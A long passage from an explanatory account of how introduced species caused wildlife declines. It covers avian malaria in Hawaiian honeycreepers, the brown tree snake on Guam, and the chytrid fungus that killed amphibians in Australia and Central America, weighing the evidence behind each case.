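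People had also driven many honeycreepers to extinction long before this. Jarvi and colleagues count 54 species, of which 14 died out after Polynesians settled the islands and are known only from bones. Another 14 died out after Europeans arrived. Van Riper and Scott (2001), in *Limiting Factors Affecting Hawaiian Native Birds*, examine six kinds of cause and warn that a species is almost never endangered for just one reason.

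### Warner's caged birds

Warner began his experiments with the Laysan finch, a honeycreeper from a remote sandy island without mosquitoes. Laysan finches brought to Honolulu had always died soon afterwards. In 1958 he kept 24 there in a cage wrapped in cheesecloth, and all stayed healthy for two months. He then removed the cloth and opened the windows. Within two weeks six birds had pox, and within a month nearly all did. They gradually weakened and died. An accident destroyed the blood samples that might have shown whether they also had malaria.

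The next year Warner took more Laysan finches to the lowlands of Kauai. He put 13 of them outdoors in a cage that mosquitoes could enter and kept another 13 in a mosquito-proof room. The first outdoor bird died after five nights, and all 13 were dead by the end of the sixteenth night. None of the indoor birds died. Several of the outdoor birds had massive malaria infections, and in one the parasite had invaded 97% of the red blood cells.

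Chance cannot plausibly explain this result, but malaria may not have been the only thing killing the outdoor birds. In Yorinks and Atkinson (2000), *Effects of Malaria on Activity Budgets of Experimentally Infected Juvenile Apapane*, the honeycreepers that died after a single infective bite died 20 to 32 days later. Warner's finches died much faster. They had probably received many bites, and he thought that blood loss had weakened them too. He reduced this problem in a follow-up experiment by putting five of the healthy indoor birds outside for only three nights before bringing them back in. Three died within 17 days, and the other two became ill.

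The Laysan finch had never lived with mosquitoes, so it might have been unusually vulnerable. In 1961 Warner therefore caught eight honeycreepers of three species in the high forests of Kauai and exposed them to mosquitoes in the lowlands. All eight had acute malaria within ten days. He exposed 11 Japanese white-eyes, an introduced species, at the same time, and only one became infected, and only lightly. This was partly because the white-eyes slept with their faces tucked into their feathers and crouched over their feet, while the honeycreepers left both bare. Warner counted five to ten times as many mosquitoes on the honeycreepers.

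He also walked up two mountainsides where native forest still reached into the lowlands. The honeycreepers began abruptly at about 600 metres, roughly where mosquitoes became scarce, although the forest looked much the same above and below. He found no malaria in the 32 wild honeycreepers whose blood he tested. All of them came from above 1,000 metres, so the result fit his theory but did not show that honeycreepers caught malaria in the wild.

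### Testing wild birds

In a 1980 abstract, *Investigation of Avian Malaria in Hawai'i's National Parks*, van Riper, van Riper and colleagues wrote that no study had yet shown conclusively that introduced disease had wiped out the native birds. Their study ran from 1977 to 1980 on the island of Hawaii and appeared in full as *The Epizootiology and Ecological Significance of Malaria in Hawaiian Land Birds* (1986). They took blood from birds at 16 sites between sea level and the tree line, counted mosquitoes, and infected six species in the laboratory.

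The parasite was present at every altitude from the shore to the tree line, but was most concentrated at middle altitudes, where the ranges of mosquitoes and native birds overlapped most. A parasite that mosquitoes spread among susceptible birds should produce this pattern, since few native birds lived in the lowlands and few mosquitoes lived in the high forests. Van Riper and colleagues concluded that malaria was limiting the numbers and range of the island's native birds, but had probably not become epidemic there until after about 1920.

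Jarvi and colleagues collected the results of their infection experiments and later ones. Researchers either injected the birds with infected blood or let infected mosquitoes bite them, which is closer to what happens in the wild.

| Bird | Deaths after injection | Deaths after mosquito bites |
|---|---|---|
| Red-billed leiothrix (introduced) | 0 of 5 | |
| Japanese white-eye (introduced) | 0 of 5 | |
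| Nutmeg mannikin (introduced) | | 0 of 7 |
| Laysan finch | 5 of 5 | |
| ʻIʻiwi | 3 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Maui ʻalauahio | | 3 of 4 |
| ʻApapane | 2 of 5 | 5 of 8 |
| Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi, high altitude | 4 of 6 | 13 of 20 |
| Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi, low altitude | 1 of 5 | |

All the native birds in the right-hand column received a single bite. None of the 17 introduced birds died, so the contrast between the two groups is very clear, but the death rates for particular species are less certain. News reports often say that malaria kills 90% of ʻiʻiwi, the scarlet honeycreeper, a figure that seems to come from these ten birds.

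Low-altitude ʻamakihi may have evolved some resistance to malaria after generations of exposure. The table is weak evidence for this, because if five deaths were distributed at random among the 11 injected ʻamakihi, at least four would be in the high-altitude group about 18% of the time. Stronger evidence is that ʻamakihi, unlike most honeycreepers, have stable populations in lowland areas with malaria.

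These experiments show how malaria affects caged birds, but deaths in the forest are harder to count because sick birds hide and people rarely find the bodies. *Avian malaria in Hawaiian forest birds* (2015), a US Geological Survey summary, still calls the evidence for malaria's role in the extinctions circumstantial and says that few studies have tried to measure deaths in the wild. The evidence that malaria keeps the most vulnerable species out of the lowlands today is much stronger than the evidence for its share of the extinctions before 1950.

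### The refuge in the mountains

High forests protect the birds because the air there is cool. Mosquitoes breed slowly in the cold, and the parasite stops developing inside them below about 13°C. In warm lowland forest, birds can catch malaria all year. Higher up, they catch it mainly in the warmer months, and on the highest slopes they rarely catch it.

Warner put the lower limit of the honeycreepers' range at about 600 metres. By 2001 most species lived only above 1,200 metres, and Jarvi and colleagues report that ʻiʻiwi rarely occurred below 1,500. They attribute part of the retreat to feral pigs and building, both of which create pools where mosquitoes breed. Warming also moves the limit uphill. Mountain air cools by roughly 6°C for every 1,000 metres of height, so one degree of warming raises a limit set by temperature by about 160 metres. Birds on Maui and Hawaii can retreat up the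 volcanoes as far as the forest goes, but those on Kauai have less room because the island's highest point is just under 1,600 metres.

The ʻakikiki, a small grey honeycreeper found only on Kauai, fell from 450 birds in 2018 to five in 2023, an average loss of about 60% a year, according to India Today NE's *Millions of mosquitoes released from helicopters in Hawaii to save rare birds*. It is now extinct in the wild, and Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026) reports research linking malaria to its disappearance. In July 2026, two scientists who work with the island's birds described a staggering recent decline among native species in an interview for Bender's *Native birds suffer dramatic decline on Kauaʻi* (2026). By November, conservationists were searching for the last honeycreepers and considering whether to move them to islands with higher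 forests, as Schneck (2026) reports in *Some Hawaiian Birds Face Extinction as Mosquitoes Spread Avian Malaria*.

In October 2023 the US Fish and Wildlife Service removed 21 species from the endangered list because they were extinct. Six were honeycreepers: the Kauai nukupuʻu (last seen in 1899), the Molokai creeper (1963), the Kauai ʻakialoa (1969), the Maui ʻākepa (1988), the Maui nukupuʻu (1996) and the poʻouli (2004). Two other birds from Kauai, a thrush and the Kauai ʻōʻō, were also among the 21. Officials wait for years of failed searches before they declare an extinction, so the announcement came long after the losses. Malaria is unlikely to have caused the extinction of the Kauai nukupuʻu if the disease became epidemic only after 1920.

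### Releasing mosquitoes to reduce mosquitoes

Treating wild birds one by one is impractical, and resistant birds put the others at greater risk. Maui Now's *Study: Nearly all forest birds can spread deadly avian malaria* (2026) describes a study that tested blood from more than 4,000 birds and found the parasite at 63 of 64 sites. Nearly every forest species, native or introduced, could infect mosquitoes, even with very few parasites in its blood. Infections can last for years, so the surviving birds are reservoir hosts, as ship rats may have been for the trypanosome on Christmas Island. Becoming rare therefore does not protect the ʻiʻiwi. Conservationists have concluded that they must target the mosquito.

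Their main method uses *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside many insects. If a male and a female carry different strains, their eggs do not hatch. Staff breed males with a strain that Hawaiian mosquitoes lack and release them in the forest. Male mosquitoes don't bite, so releasing them does not spread disease. If nine released males compete equally with each wild one, only one mating in ten produces young, and the population shrinks unless each fertile female leaves at least ten surviving daughters. As wild males become fewer, the same weekly release produces a higher ratio of released males to wild ones.

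A coalition called Birds, Not Mosquitoes started releasing male mosquitoes on Maui in November 2023 and on Kauai in February 2025. Helicopters and drones drop paper-pulp pods, each holding about a thousand males, along a planned flight line (Doucette, *Holding the Mosquito Line*, 2026). By June 2024 the Maui operation was releasing 250,000 males a week. On Kauai staff also apply a bacterial larvicide and keep some of the rarest birds in a breeding programme as insurance, according to Kauai Now (2025).

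Scientific American reports that the method cut the number of dengue-carrying mosquitoes on two islands in China by 90%. The same reduction in Hawaii might not be enough to stop bird malaria. Other things being equal, R0 for malaria is proportional to the number of mosquitoes per bird. A 90% cut would lower an R0 of 5 to 0.5, and the disease would die out locally, but an R0 of 20 would fall only to 2, and the disease would continue. The forests are also steep and remote, and mosquitoes can fly back in from untreated land.

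The coalition has received more than $49 million from the federal government and $2.4 million from the state. Greenaway (2026), in *In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan*, writes that the launch brought rare optimism but that three years later it is less clear how to proceed. Seventeen of the original 50 to 60 honeycreeper species remain.

### The birds disappear from Guam

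Guam is a US island of about 540 square kilometres in the western Pacific. The brown tree snake (*Boiga irregularis*) probably arrived as a stowaway in military cargo in the late 1940s or early 1950s, according to *The snake that ate Guam* (Pimm, 1987). People living in and around Santa Rita, a village next to the naval port, were the first to see it. The snake is active at night and spends much of its time in trees, so few people noticed how far it had spread.

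In the 1960s biologists noticed that birds were disappearing from the south of Guam. By 1979 the native forest birds remained only at the northern tip, in 5 to 10% of their former range, even though there was plenty of suitable forest elsewhere. By 1985 most species were gone or confined to small, isolated areas.

According to TIEE, a collection of ecology teaching material, the two popular explanations in the 1980s were disease and pesticides left over from the war. Both were reasonable, since pesticides were known to kill birds and Warner's work in Hawaii had shown that disease could wipe out a forest's birds without damaging the trees. There was no comparable precedent for a snake. Snakes eat birds in many parts of the world without exterminating them, and people seldom met this one, so it did not seem abundant enough to do so.

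### Savidge's search for a disease

Guam's wildlife division hired Julie Savidge to find the disease that was killing the birds. Her 1986 thesis, *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna*, starts from the fact that bird numbers on nearby islands had stayed fairly stable. Whatever was killing Guam's birds was therefore probably something those islands lacked.

She first searched the island's forests and birds for the disease, together with pathologists and pesticide specialists, but *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* reports that she found no sign of it. A separate study of pesticides did not explain the losses either. An earlier disease remained possible, because most of the birds had disappeared before anyone could test them. But the surviving populations were still shrinking, so an active epidemic should have left some sick birds.

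Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, found that the birds' range had contracted as the snake's expanded. This made the snake a serious candidate for the cause, but it was not enough by itself, since a disease or a second predator that arrived at the same port could have spread in a similar way.

The traps provided more direct evidence because they measured snake predation, the supposed cause of the decline, without relying on old records. Savidge baited funnel traps with live birds and set them in different parts of the island. Snakes took exceptionally many of the bait birds where wild birds had declined, and few or none where wild bird populations were stable.

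The losses among other animals make it unlikely that something else killed the birds and left the snakes hungrier and more willing to enter traps. Guam's lizards and mammals had declined too, and snakes also raided domestic animals. A bird disease would not have killed lizards. This evidence, along with the failure to find a disease or pesticide responsible, convinced most biologists that the snake had caused the birds' decline.

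Lizards and small mammals could support a dense population of snakes even after birds had become scarce, and the snakes kept eating any bird or egg they found. The birds were naive prey, like those on Big South Cape.

### What Guam lost

*Extinctions and Loss of Species from Guam*, from the US government research centre FORT, reports that nine of 11 native forest birds have disappeared from the island, including five species or subspecies that lived only there. Island Conservation (2025) puts the loss at ten of 12 and calls the other two functionally extinct, meaning too few remain to fill their former role in the forest. The totals probably differ because the two lists include different birds. The bridled white-eye, one of the five found only on Guam, was on the same list of extinctions in 2023 as the Hawaiian honeycreepers.

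The loss of the birds changed the forest as well. In a 2012 study, the ecologist Haldre Rogers and colleagues counted spider webs on Guam and on nearby islands that still had birds. They reported 40 times as many spiders on Guam in the wet season and 2.3 times as many in the dry season. Birds eat spiders and compete with them for insects, so spiders could benefit when birds disappear. But Guam differs from its neighbours in other ways too, and the large gap between seasons suggests that birds are only part of the explanation.

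Many of the trees relied on birds to carry their seeds. Without birds, most fruit falls beneath the parent tree, where seedlings are crowded and often do badly. Seeds of some species also germinate better after passing through a bird. In 2017 Rogers and colleagues estimated that the loss of birds had reduced new seedlings of two common kinds of tree by 61 to 92%. Adult trees can live for decades, so the forest may keep changing for a long time even if nothing else happens to it.

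Two of the five endemic birds, the Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher (or sihek), survived because people took them into captivity. The kingfisher was last seen in the wild in 1988. Biologists caught 29 kingfishers in the 1980s, and only 16 bred, according to *Guam kingfishers, extinct in the wild, breed at Smithsonian facility* (Hagi, 2026). About 140 of their descendants were alive in July 2026.

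The sihek, or Guam kingfisher, cannot yet return to Guam because the tree snakes are still there. In 2024 conservationists sent nine birds to Palmyra Atoll, a predator-free nature reserve about 1,600 kilometres south of Honolulu. Nine birds were still there in the summer of 2026, when CBS News' *How 4 chicks at the National Aviary are helping* (2026) described a first chick hatched outside human care as still a hope. The Nature Conservancy's *The Sihek (Guam Kingfisher) Finds Hope on Palmyra Atoll* says that the birds are now breeding there. Zoos planned to send as many as eight more, and in November Z100 Portland's *Rare Oregon Zoo Bird Headed For Wild Release* (2026) reported that one from Oregon would join them.

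### Noticing the newcomer too early to fear it

People noticed both animals soon after they arrived. Residents of Maui complained about the mosquito within a year, and residents of Guam saw snakes near the port in the early 1950s. But it took about 140 years to connect the mosquito with the dying birds, or about 40 counting from when malaria probably became epidemic. For the snake, it took 35 to 40 years.

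Some of the delay was unavoidable. Nobody knew that mosquitoes could carry malaria from bird to bird until Ronald Ross showed it in India in 1898, and bird malaria may not have reached Hawaii by then. The Guam investigators had better tools, but they began with the explanations that had been right elsewhere.

Meanwhile both animals became much harder to remove. Suppose ten snakes landed on Guam and their number doubled every two years. After ten years there would have been 320, fewer than one per square kilometre, and no noticeable loss of birds. After 36 years there would have been 2.6 million. The real population did not grow so regularly, but any steadily doubling population creates the same problem, because while the animals are few enough to remove easily, they do too little harm for anyone to try. By the time Savidge published her evidence, snakes occupied the whole island. In Hawaii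 the mosquito had spread from one stream to the lowlands of every main island more than a century before Warner caged his finches.

Early action might have failed. Treating the stream on Maui could have killed the first larvae, but other ships were arriving with water that could also have carried larvae. On Guam, a few hundred nocturnal snakes in dense forest would have been very hard to find, and in 1955 nobody had a trap designed to catch them.

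## Frogs disappear and a fungus is found, 1989 to 2009

Biologists on Guam had suspected a disease before they found that a snake was killing the island's birds. When frogs began to vanish around the world, many biologists doubted for years that disease was responsible, or even that the losses were real. That changed after pathologists found a fungus in the skin of dead frogs from two continents.

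### The golden toad and the reports of 1989

In September 1989 herpetologists, who study amphibians and reptiles, held their first world congress in Canterbury, England. Attendees who worked in different countries found that they had seen similar losses. Frogs that had been common a few years earlier were gone, often from national parks and other protected land.

The golden toad of Costa Rica became the best-known case. It lived only in a few square kilometres of cloud forest at Monteverde, where the bright orange males gathered at temporary pools to breed. Martha Crump and colleagues counted more than 1,500 toads at the main breeding site in 1987. In 1988 they found one there and nine more nearby. One toad appeared in 1989, and nobody has recorded another since. At first it was reasonable to hope the rest were alive, because golden toads spent most of the year out of sight and might have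 been waiting underground for a wetter season.

Karen Lips, then a graduate student, saw something similar further south. In *Witnessing extinction in real time*, Lips (2018) recalls returning early in 1993 to her study site near the Panamanian border to watch a related toad breed. The toads never came out, and her treefrogs were missing too. She blamed the weather, her technique and the brightness of her headlamp. By 1996 amphibian numbers at the site had fallen by 90%, although the forest looked the same. She had found hardly any bodies to examine for a cause.

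### The explanations before the fungus

Some biologists thought the declines were ordinary fluctuations. In 1991, Joseph Pechmann and colleagues published a twelve-year study of a pond in South Carolina showing that amphibian numbers could rise and fall enormously without any obvious human cause. Someone who starts counting in a good year will usually see a decline. But fluctuation doesn't easily explain why many species would disappear from one place together. In 1997, Alan Pounds and colleagues reported that about 20 of the 50 species of frogs and toads around Monteverde had vanished, more than they would expect from normal fluctuations.

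Habitat loss, the most familiar threat to amphibians, could not explain why they were disappearing from forests that were still standing. Pollution could reach a protected forest in rain or mist, but nobody had identified a chemical that killed so many kinds of frog and nothing else.

Ultraviolet light was another suspected cause, because the thinning ozone layer let more of it through. In 1994 Andrew Blaustein and colleagues reported that in an experiment at Oregon lakes, the eggs of two declining species survived better under filters that blocked ultraviolet light. This was good evidence about eggs in clear, shallow mountain water, but it was harder to apply to frogs active at night beneath a dense rainforest canopy.

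Climate better explained the loss of the golden toad, which vanished after an unusually warm and dry season in 1986–87. Drought could have killed the toads directly or made them more vulnerable to a disease or pollutant. Lips remembers that the main difficulty was the number of species involved. None of the suspected threats normally wiped out several species at once while leaving their habitat intact.

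### An epidemic on the Queensland coast

At least 14 species of stream-dwelling frogs had disappeared or declined by more than 90% in the mountain rainforests of eastern Australia within 15 years. Laurance, McDonald and Speare (1996) argued in *Epidemic disease and the catastrophic decline of Australian rain forest frogs* that a disease was responsible. They gave eight lines of evidence for a fast-moving epidemic. They also argued that such a deadly pathogen was probably new to these forests, and suggested that the aquarium fish trade could carry such diseases between continents.

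The declines had happened in sequence from south to north. According to *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline*, they began in 1979–1981 in the Conondale and Blackall ranges, in 1985–1986 around Eungella, roughly 750 kilometres north-west, and in 1990–1995 in the Wet Tropics, another 500 kilometres on. A single epidemic would have had to spread 100 kilometres a year or more.

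Frogs could decline very quickly within a region. Schloegel and colleagues (2006) cite earlier counts of the sharp-snouted day frog, a small stream frog of northern Queensland. Observers recorded 48 calling males along 100 metres of stream in 1989. The next year they found one adult and several tadpoles.

Ross Alford and Stephen Richards replied in 1997 that the evidence for an epidemic was lacking. Hero and Gillespie (1997), in *Epidemic Disease and Amphibian Declines in Australia*, objected that Laurance's team had considered only a virus as the likely pathogen, and wanted thorough tests before anyone accepted the conclusion. The criticism was reasonable, because three regions will fall into geographical order by chance one time in three, and nobody had yet identified a pathogen. Laurance's team was right that there was an epidemic, but the pathogen was not a virus.

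### Dead frogs from two continents

The search needed fresh carcasses, which are hard to get because small frogs rot quickly and other animals eat them. Biologists collected the first ones from an Australian die-off in 1993, at Big Tableland in northern Queensland (Berger's 2001 thesis, *Diseases in Australian frogs*). A team also took apparently healthy day frogs and tadpoles from the site to start a captive population, but none survived.

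Lips had moved her work to Fortuna, a protected forest in western Panama with more than 40 species of amphibians. In December 1996, frogs there began dying in her team's hands. Her team found dozens of dead or dying animals over the next few weeks, so she finally had bodies to send to a laboratory.

*Chytridiomycosis causes amphibian mortality associated with population declines in the rain forests* (Berger, Speare and colleagues, 1998) compared the animals from Australia and Panama. The internal organs showed no consistent damage, but the skin was full of round, spore-producing bodies of an unknown fungus. Its structure and DNA placed it among the chytrids, a group of mostly harmless fungi that live in soil and water. Nobody had previously found a chytrid that parasitized a vertebrate. With an electron microscope, the researchers could see no significant difference between the fungus from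 the two countries.

They also looked for other causes of death. They tried to grow viruses from 23 Australian and 26 Panamanian frogs and found none, and no bacterial species appeared in more than 44% of the sick and dead animals in any wild group. The fungus could still have invaded frogs already dying of something else, so the team ran an infection trial on 14 captive-bred siblings.

Six of the frogs went into water containing skin scrapings from a frog that had died of the disease. Four others got water that had held infected scrapings but had then passed through a very fine filter, and four got no treatment. All six frogs in the unfiltered water were dead or dying within 10 to 18 days, while the eight controls were still healthy after 22 days. If exposure had made no difference, the chance that the six sick frogs would be exactly the six exposed ones was 1 in 3,003.

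The filter held back the fungus but should have let viruses and dissolved poisons through. Since the controls stayed healthy, viruses and poisons were unlikely causes. But the filter would also have held back many bacteria, and the scrapings were not pure, so Berger and colleagues called the trial preliminary.

To find out whether the fungus could kill healthy frogs by itself, researchers needed to infect them with it alone. Joyce Longcore, a specialist in chytrids, grew it in pure culture from a blue poison dart frog that had died at the National Zoo in Washington. Longcore, Allan Pessier and Donald Nichols named it *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, or Bd, in 1999. Nichols and colleagues reported in 2001 that captive-bred poison dart frogs exposed to the cultured fungus developed fatal chytridiomycosis, while unexposed frogs did not.

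The chytrid fungus does not always kill the frogs it infects. Voyles's 2009 doctoral thesis, *Virulence and pathogenesis of chytridiomycosis*, describes a strain that killed 90% of the green tree frogs in one experiment. In another experiment with almost the same methods, 14 of 20 frogs became infected and none died. The cultures had been kept at different temperatures and the frogs had spent different lengths of time in captivity, but Voyles could not say which difference mattered.

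The trials also did not show whether Bd was new to the forests. Berger and colleagues considered whether people had introduced the fungus to frogs with no previous exposure, or whether it had lived there harmlessly until it became more virulent or the frogs became more susceptible. They found no chytrids in 28 preserved frogs collected at Central American sites one to ten years before the declines, or in toe clippings from 42 healthy frogs in south-eastern Australia. This was weak evidence for a recent arrival. If 10% of the Central American frogs had been infected, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all 28 tested clean, even with a perfect test. Microscopes also miss light infections that later DNA tests can detect.

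### How Bd lives

Bd spreads by zoospores, single cells that swim with a tail. When a zoospore reaches an amphibian's skin, it loses the tail, forms a wall around itself and grows into a sporangium, a small sac in which new zoospores develop. The sporangium releases them through a tube that opens at the skin's surface. They may infect the same animal again or swim to another. Schilliger, Paillusseau and colleagues report in *Major Emerging Fungal Diseases of Reptiles and Amphibians* (2023) that the fungus matures in four to five days at 22°C in the laboratory.

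A zoospore swims only about two centimetres a day in still water, or roughly seven metres a year, so swimming cannot explain an epidemic that crosses Queensland. Streams carry zoospores much faster. Schilliger and colleagues add that birds can carry the fungus on their feet and feathers, and people can carry it on boots, vehicles and equipment. Drying easily kills the fungus, but it can survive for months in water and moist soil.

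Cool, wet mountains suit the fungus. Gómez-Benitez, Reyes-Velázquez and colleagues (2025) report in *Ecophysiological Suitability of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Mexico* that it grows at 4 to 25°C and grows best at 17 to 25°C, and that temperatures above 30°C kill its zoospores. Cold slows its growth but keeps its zoospores active longer, for 15 to 22 days at 13°C compared with about ten at 25°C.

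Bd grows in tissue that contains keratin, the tough protein in the outer skin of adult frogs. A tadpole has keratin only around its mouth, and usually survives infection there. When it turns into a frog, keratin forms over its whole body and the fungus can spread. In the captive colonies that Berger's team examined, more than 90% of one species died two to three weeks after this change. Because tadpoles usually survive infection, biologists still saw them in streams where the adults had gone. Those tadpoles could keep the fungus alive while they grew, then die of it as young frogs.

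### How a skin infection stops the heart

For ten years after Berger's paper, nobody knew how such a shallow infection killed. The fungus might release a poison, or it might damage the skin badly enough to kill the frog. Frogs breathe and drink through their skin, which also controls the movement of salts. A frog's blood is much saltier than fresh water, so a frog in fresh water constantly risks losing salt. Cells in its skin pump sodium back in.

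Voyles compared blood from seven green tree frogs that had severe chytridiomycosis with blood from five that looked healthy. Three of those five had light infections and two had none. The differences in salts in the table are all statistically significant, but the differences in red cells and in albumin, a blood protein, are not.

| | Healthy-looking frogs | Severely ill frogs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
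| Sodium (millimoles per litre) | 102.8 | 74.4 | −28% |
| Potassium (millimoles per litre) | 2.74 | 1.5 | −45% |
| Chloride (millimoles per litre) | 79 | 47.3 | −40% |
| Magnesium (millimoles per litre) | 0.98 | 0.3 | −69% |
| Albumin (grams per litre) | 26.6 | 30.1 | not significant |
| Red cells (% of blood volume) | 22.8 | 26.5 | not significant |

The last two rows help to explain the others. If the sick frogs had absorbed too much water, it would have diluted their proteins and red cells as well as their salts. Only the salts fell, so the frogs had probably lost salt. But the group was small, and dying frogs might lose salt whatever is killing them.

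Voyles and colleagues therefore tested the skin itself in *Pathogenesis of Chytridiomycosis, a Cause of Catastrophic Amphibian Declines* (2009). They clamped pieces of skin between two chambers of fluid and measured the electric current that salts carried across. Skin from diseased frogs carried less than half as much current as healthy skin. The diseased frogs' blood had about 20% less sodium and about 50% less potassium than normal.

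Heart muscle needs the right balance of these salts to keep beating. The researchers implanted transmitters in the frogs to record their hearts continuously, and in the final hours the heartbeat changed and then stopped. They also gave some sick frogs a salt supplement. These frogs lived longer than the untreated ones, and some became strong enough to climb out of their water bowls. But Black (2009) reported for the BBC that the improvement lasted only hours or days before they all died.

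The supplement is the best evidence that losing salts helps to kill the frogs, because replacing the salts should not have prolonged life if low levels were only a side effect of dying. Salt loss may not be the whole explanation, though. The damaged skin also takes in less oxygen, which could strain the heart, and the kidney findings were inconclusive. A researcher quoted in The Scientist's *Frog fungus disrupts skin function* said that the work needed repeating in other susceptible species. But all amphibians depend on their skin, so this mechanism could explain why one fungus kills so many kinds of them.

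### Waiting for the fungus at El Copé

By the late 1990s Lips thought an epidemic was moving through Central America from the north-west. Amphibian populations at her site in southern Costa Rica had collapsed between 1993 and 1996, and those at Fortuna, further along the mountains, had followed in 1996–97. If she was right, it would next reach forests to the east that were still healthy. In a national park at El Copé in central Panama, she set up transects, fixed lines along which her team counted amphibians, and waited for six years.

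Lips's graduate students called in September 2004 to say they were finding dead frogs. She had been at the site two months earlier, when nothing looked unusual. The team hired more people and surveyed every transect daily to collect as many bodies as possible. Before the outbreak, recording all the animals along one 200-metre transect took five hours. By January, the team could finish two or three transects in an hour, so the time spent on each had fallen by at least 90%. Survey time is only a rough guide to the number of frogs, but a drop this large leaves little doubt that most of them had disappeared within four months.

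*Emerging infectious disease and the loss of biodiversity* (Lips, Brem and colleagues, 2006) reported the outbreak at El Copé, where the fungus killed frogs and salamanders from eight families. Biologists had generally thought that a disease rarely exterminates its hosts, though models of infection later helped to qualify their reasons. Alford, a co-author of the paper, had disputed the epidemic explanation in Australia nine years earlier.

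This was much stronger evidence than the sequence of declines in Queensland, which people reconstructed afterwards, because Lips had predicted where the disease would go and recorded the animals before it arrived. Earlier samples from the site had also shown no sign of Bd, and *Evolutionary ecology of host competence after a chytrid outbreak* (2023) still treats the fungus as absent from El Copé before 2004. Sampling can't prove that no frog carried it, but would probably have detected a fungus that had been common there for years without harming the frogs.

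Researchers had no comparable forest nearby that they could keep free of the fungus, so some other change in 2004 might have contributed to the deaths. But that change would need to have killed many species within months while leaving the forest intact, which the fungus found on the dead frogs was already known to do.

In *Epidemic disease decimates amphibian abundance, species diversity, and evolutionary history* (2010), Crawford, Lips and Bermingham used DNA to separate species that look alike, and found that 30 amphibian species, 41% of the total, had disappeared from El Copé. Five of the 30 had no scientific name. Some of the lost species survived elsewhere, but a species with a small range could lose every population this way. The losses were scattered at random across the amphibian family tree.

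Snakes that ate frogs also declined, and algae grew in thick patches in the streams where tadpoles had grazed. When Costa Rican biologists visited El Copé, Lips found them wandering about in disbelief at the number of frogs. They were too young to have seen their own forests before the losses, and she had to tell them that Costa Rica had once been like this.

### Did warming start the outbreaks?

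People who accepted that Bd killed the frogs could still disagree about why the epidemics began when they did. In 2006 Pounds and colleagues argued in *Nature* that global warming had triggered the epidemics. They studied harlequin frogs, a group of about 110 brightly coloured species in Central and South America. Around two-thirds of these species had disappeared, and most of those were last seen just after a relatively warm year.

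Bd does well in the cool, so Pounds and colleagues needed to explain how warming could help it. They proposed that warming had increased cloud cover in the mountains. Cloud keeps days cooler and nights warmer, so temperatures would stay closer to those at which Bd grows best. If this was right, the fungus might have been in some forests for years before the climate made it deadly, which was the second of the two possibilities Berger's team had raised.

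Two replies appeared in 2008. In one, *Riding the Wave*, Lips and colleagues mapped when and where frogs had declined and found that the pattern fitted a fungus spreading outwards from a few introductions. They found no evidence that climate had driven the spread. They also questioned dating a decline by the year a rare frog was last seen, because that year depends partly on when people went looking. The decline could have begun several years earlier or later.

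Jason Rohr and colleagues pointed out that temperatures and extinctions had both risen over the same decades, and that any two things that rise together will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. To illustrate this, they compared the extinctions with the region's beer and banana production, and both predicted the losses better than air temperature did. The correlation with temperature was therefore weak evidence that warming had caused the extinctions, though the comparison did not show that warming was harmless.

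Other researchers at the time gave climate a smaller role. La Marca, Lips and colleagues wrote in *Catastrophic population declines and extinctions* that Bd might explain the losses of harlequin frogs in undisturbed highland forest, and that climate change might also have contributed. Wake and Vredenburg wrote in *Are we in the midst of the sixth mass extinction?* (2008) that warming might make the disease worse.

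Later work weakened the case for warming as the trigger, without ruling out an effect of weather. In 2010 Kevin Anchukaitis and Michael Evans used the chemistry of tree trunks to reconstruct a century of dry seasons at Monteverde. They found that the season before the golden toads vanished was exceptionally dry, but they attributed this to El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that recurs every few years, and found no long-term drying trend. Rohr and Thomas Raffel reported the same year that, after removing the shared upward trend, temperature swings linked to El Niño still predicted the disappearance of harlequin frogs. Frogs may cope badly with sudden changes in temperature, so these swings could make an outbreak worse.

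Tina Cheng and colleagues tested museum specimens for Bd in 2011 and found that it appeared at Monteverde at about the time of the losses there. This makes Bd the most likely cause of the golden toad's extinction, although the dry season may have contributed by crowding the last toads around the few remaining pools. The fungus has also kept moving east in Panama. *The Lethal Fungus Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis Is Present in Lowland Tropical Forests* (2014) reports two infected frogs among 93 caught in 2010 near the Darién, which biologists had considered one of the last areas in Central America without the fungus.

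Most researchers now think that the great die-offs began when Bd reached amphibians that had never been exposed to it, and that temperature and moisture affect how severe the die-offs become. A Costa Rican stream frog, *Craugastor ranoides*, for example, has disappeared from most of its former range but survives on a hot, dry peninsula in the north-west. *Amphibian diversity across three adjacent ecosystems in Área de Conservación Guanacaste* (2023) suggests that these conditions have helped to prevent outbreaks there.

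## Where the fungus came from and how many species it destroyed, 2004 to 2026

Biologists have proposed Africa, North America, South America, Japan and Korea as the original home of Bd. They have also disagreed about how many species it destroyed, because most of the losses happened before anyone knew the fungus existed.

### The clawed frog and the pregnancy test

In *Origin of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus*, Weldon, du Preez and colleagues (2004) argued that the fungus came from southern Africa. They took foot webbing from 697 clawed frogs in five museums and checked it for the fungus under a microscope. The frogs dated from 1871 to 2001, and 19 (2.7%) carried the fungus. The oldest infected frog was an African clawed frog (*Xenopus laevis*) from 1938, 23 years before the earliest case then known from anywhere else, a frog from Quebec.

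The clawed frog could have carried the fungus abroad. It shows no sign of illness in the wild, and people shipped it around the world for use in pregnancy tests. Researchers found in the 1930s that a female lays eggs after being injected with a pregnant woman's urine, so laboratories bought live frogs. A single South African hatchery handled the trade. It distributed 10,866 frogs in 1949, including 3,803 sent abroad, and 20,942 in 1970, including 4,950 sent abroad. Clawed frogs later bred in the wild in Britain, the United States and Chile and on Ascension Island, where they could have infected local amphibians.

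Weldon and colleagues listed seven features they expected the fungus's original home to have. For example, its hosts there should stay healthy, the earliest record should come from there, and infection should not become more common over time. They thought southern Africa had six of them.

Some of this evidence was weak. The museums had only 19 frogs from before 1931. If 2.7% of frogs carried Bd then too, there was a 59% chance that all 19 would test negative, so the survey could not show whether the fungus had arrived in the 1930s or thousands of years earlier. The infection rate was 1.3% up to 1970 and 3.1% afterwards, which could be chance or a real increase. The location of the earliest record may also reflect where people have searched most rather than where the fungus came from.

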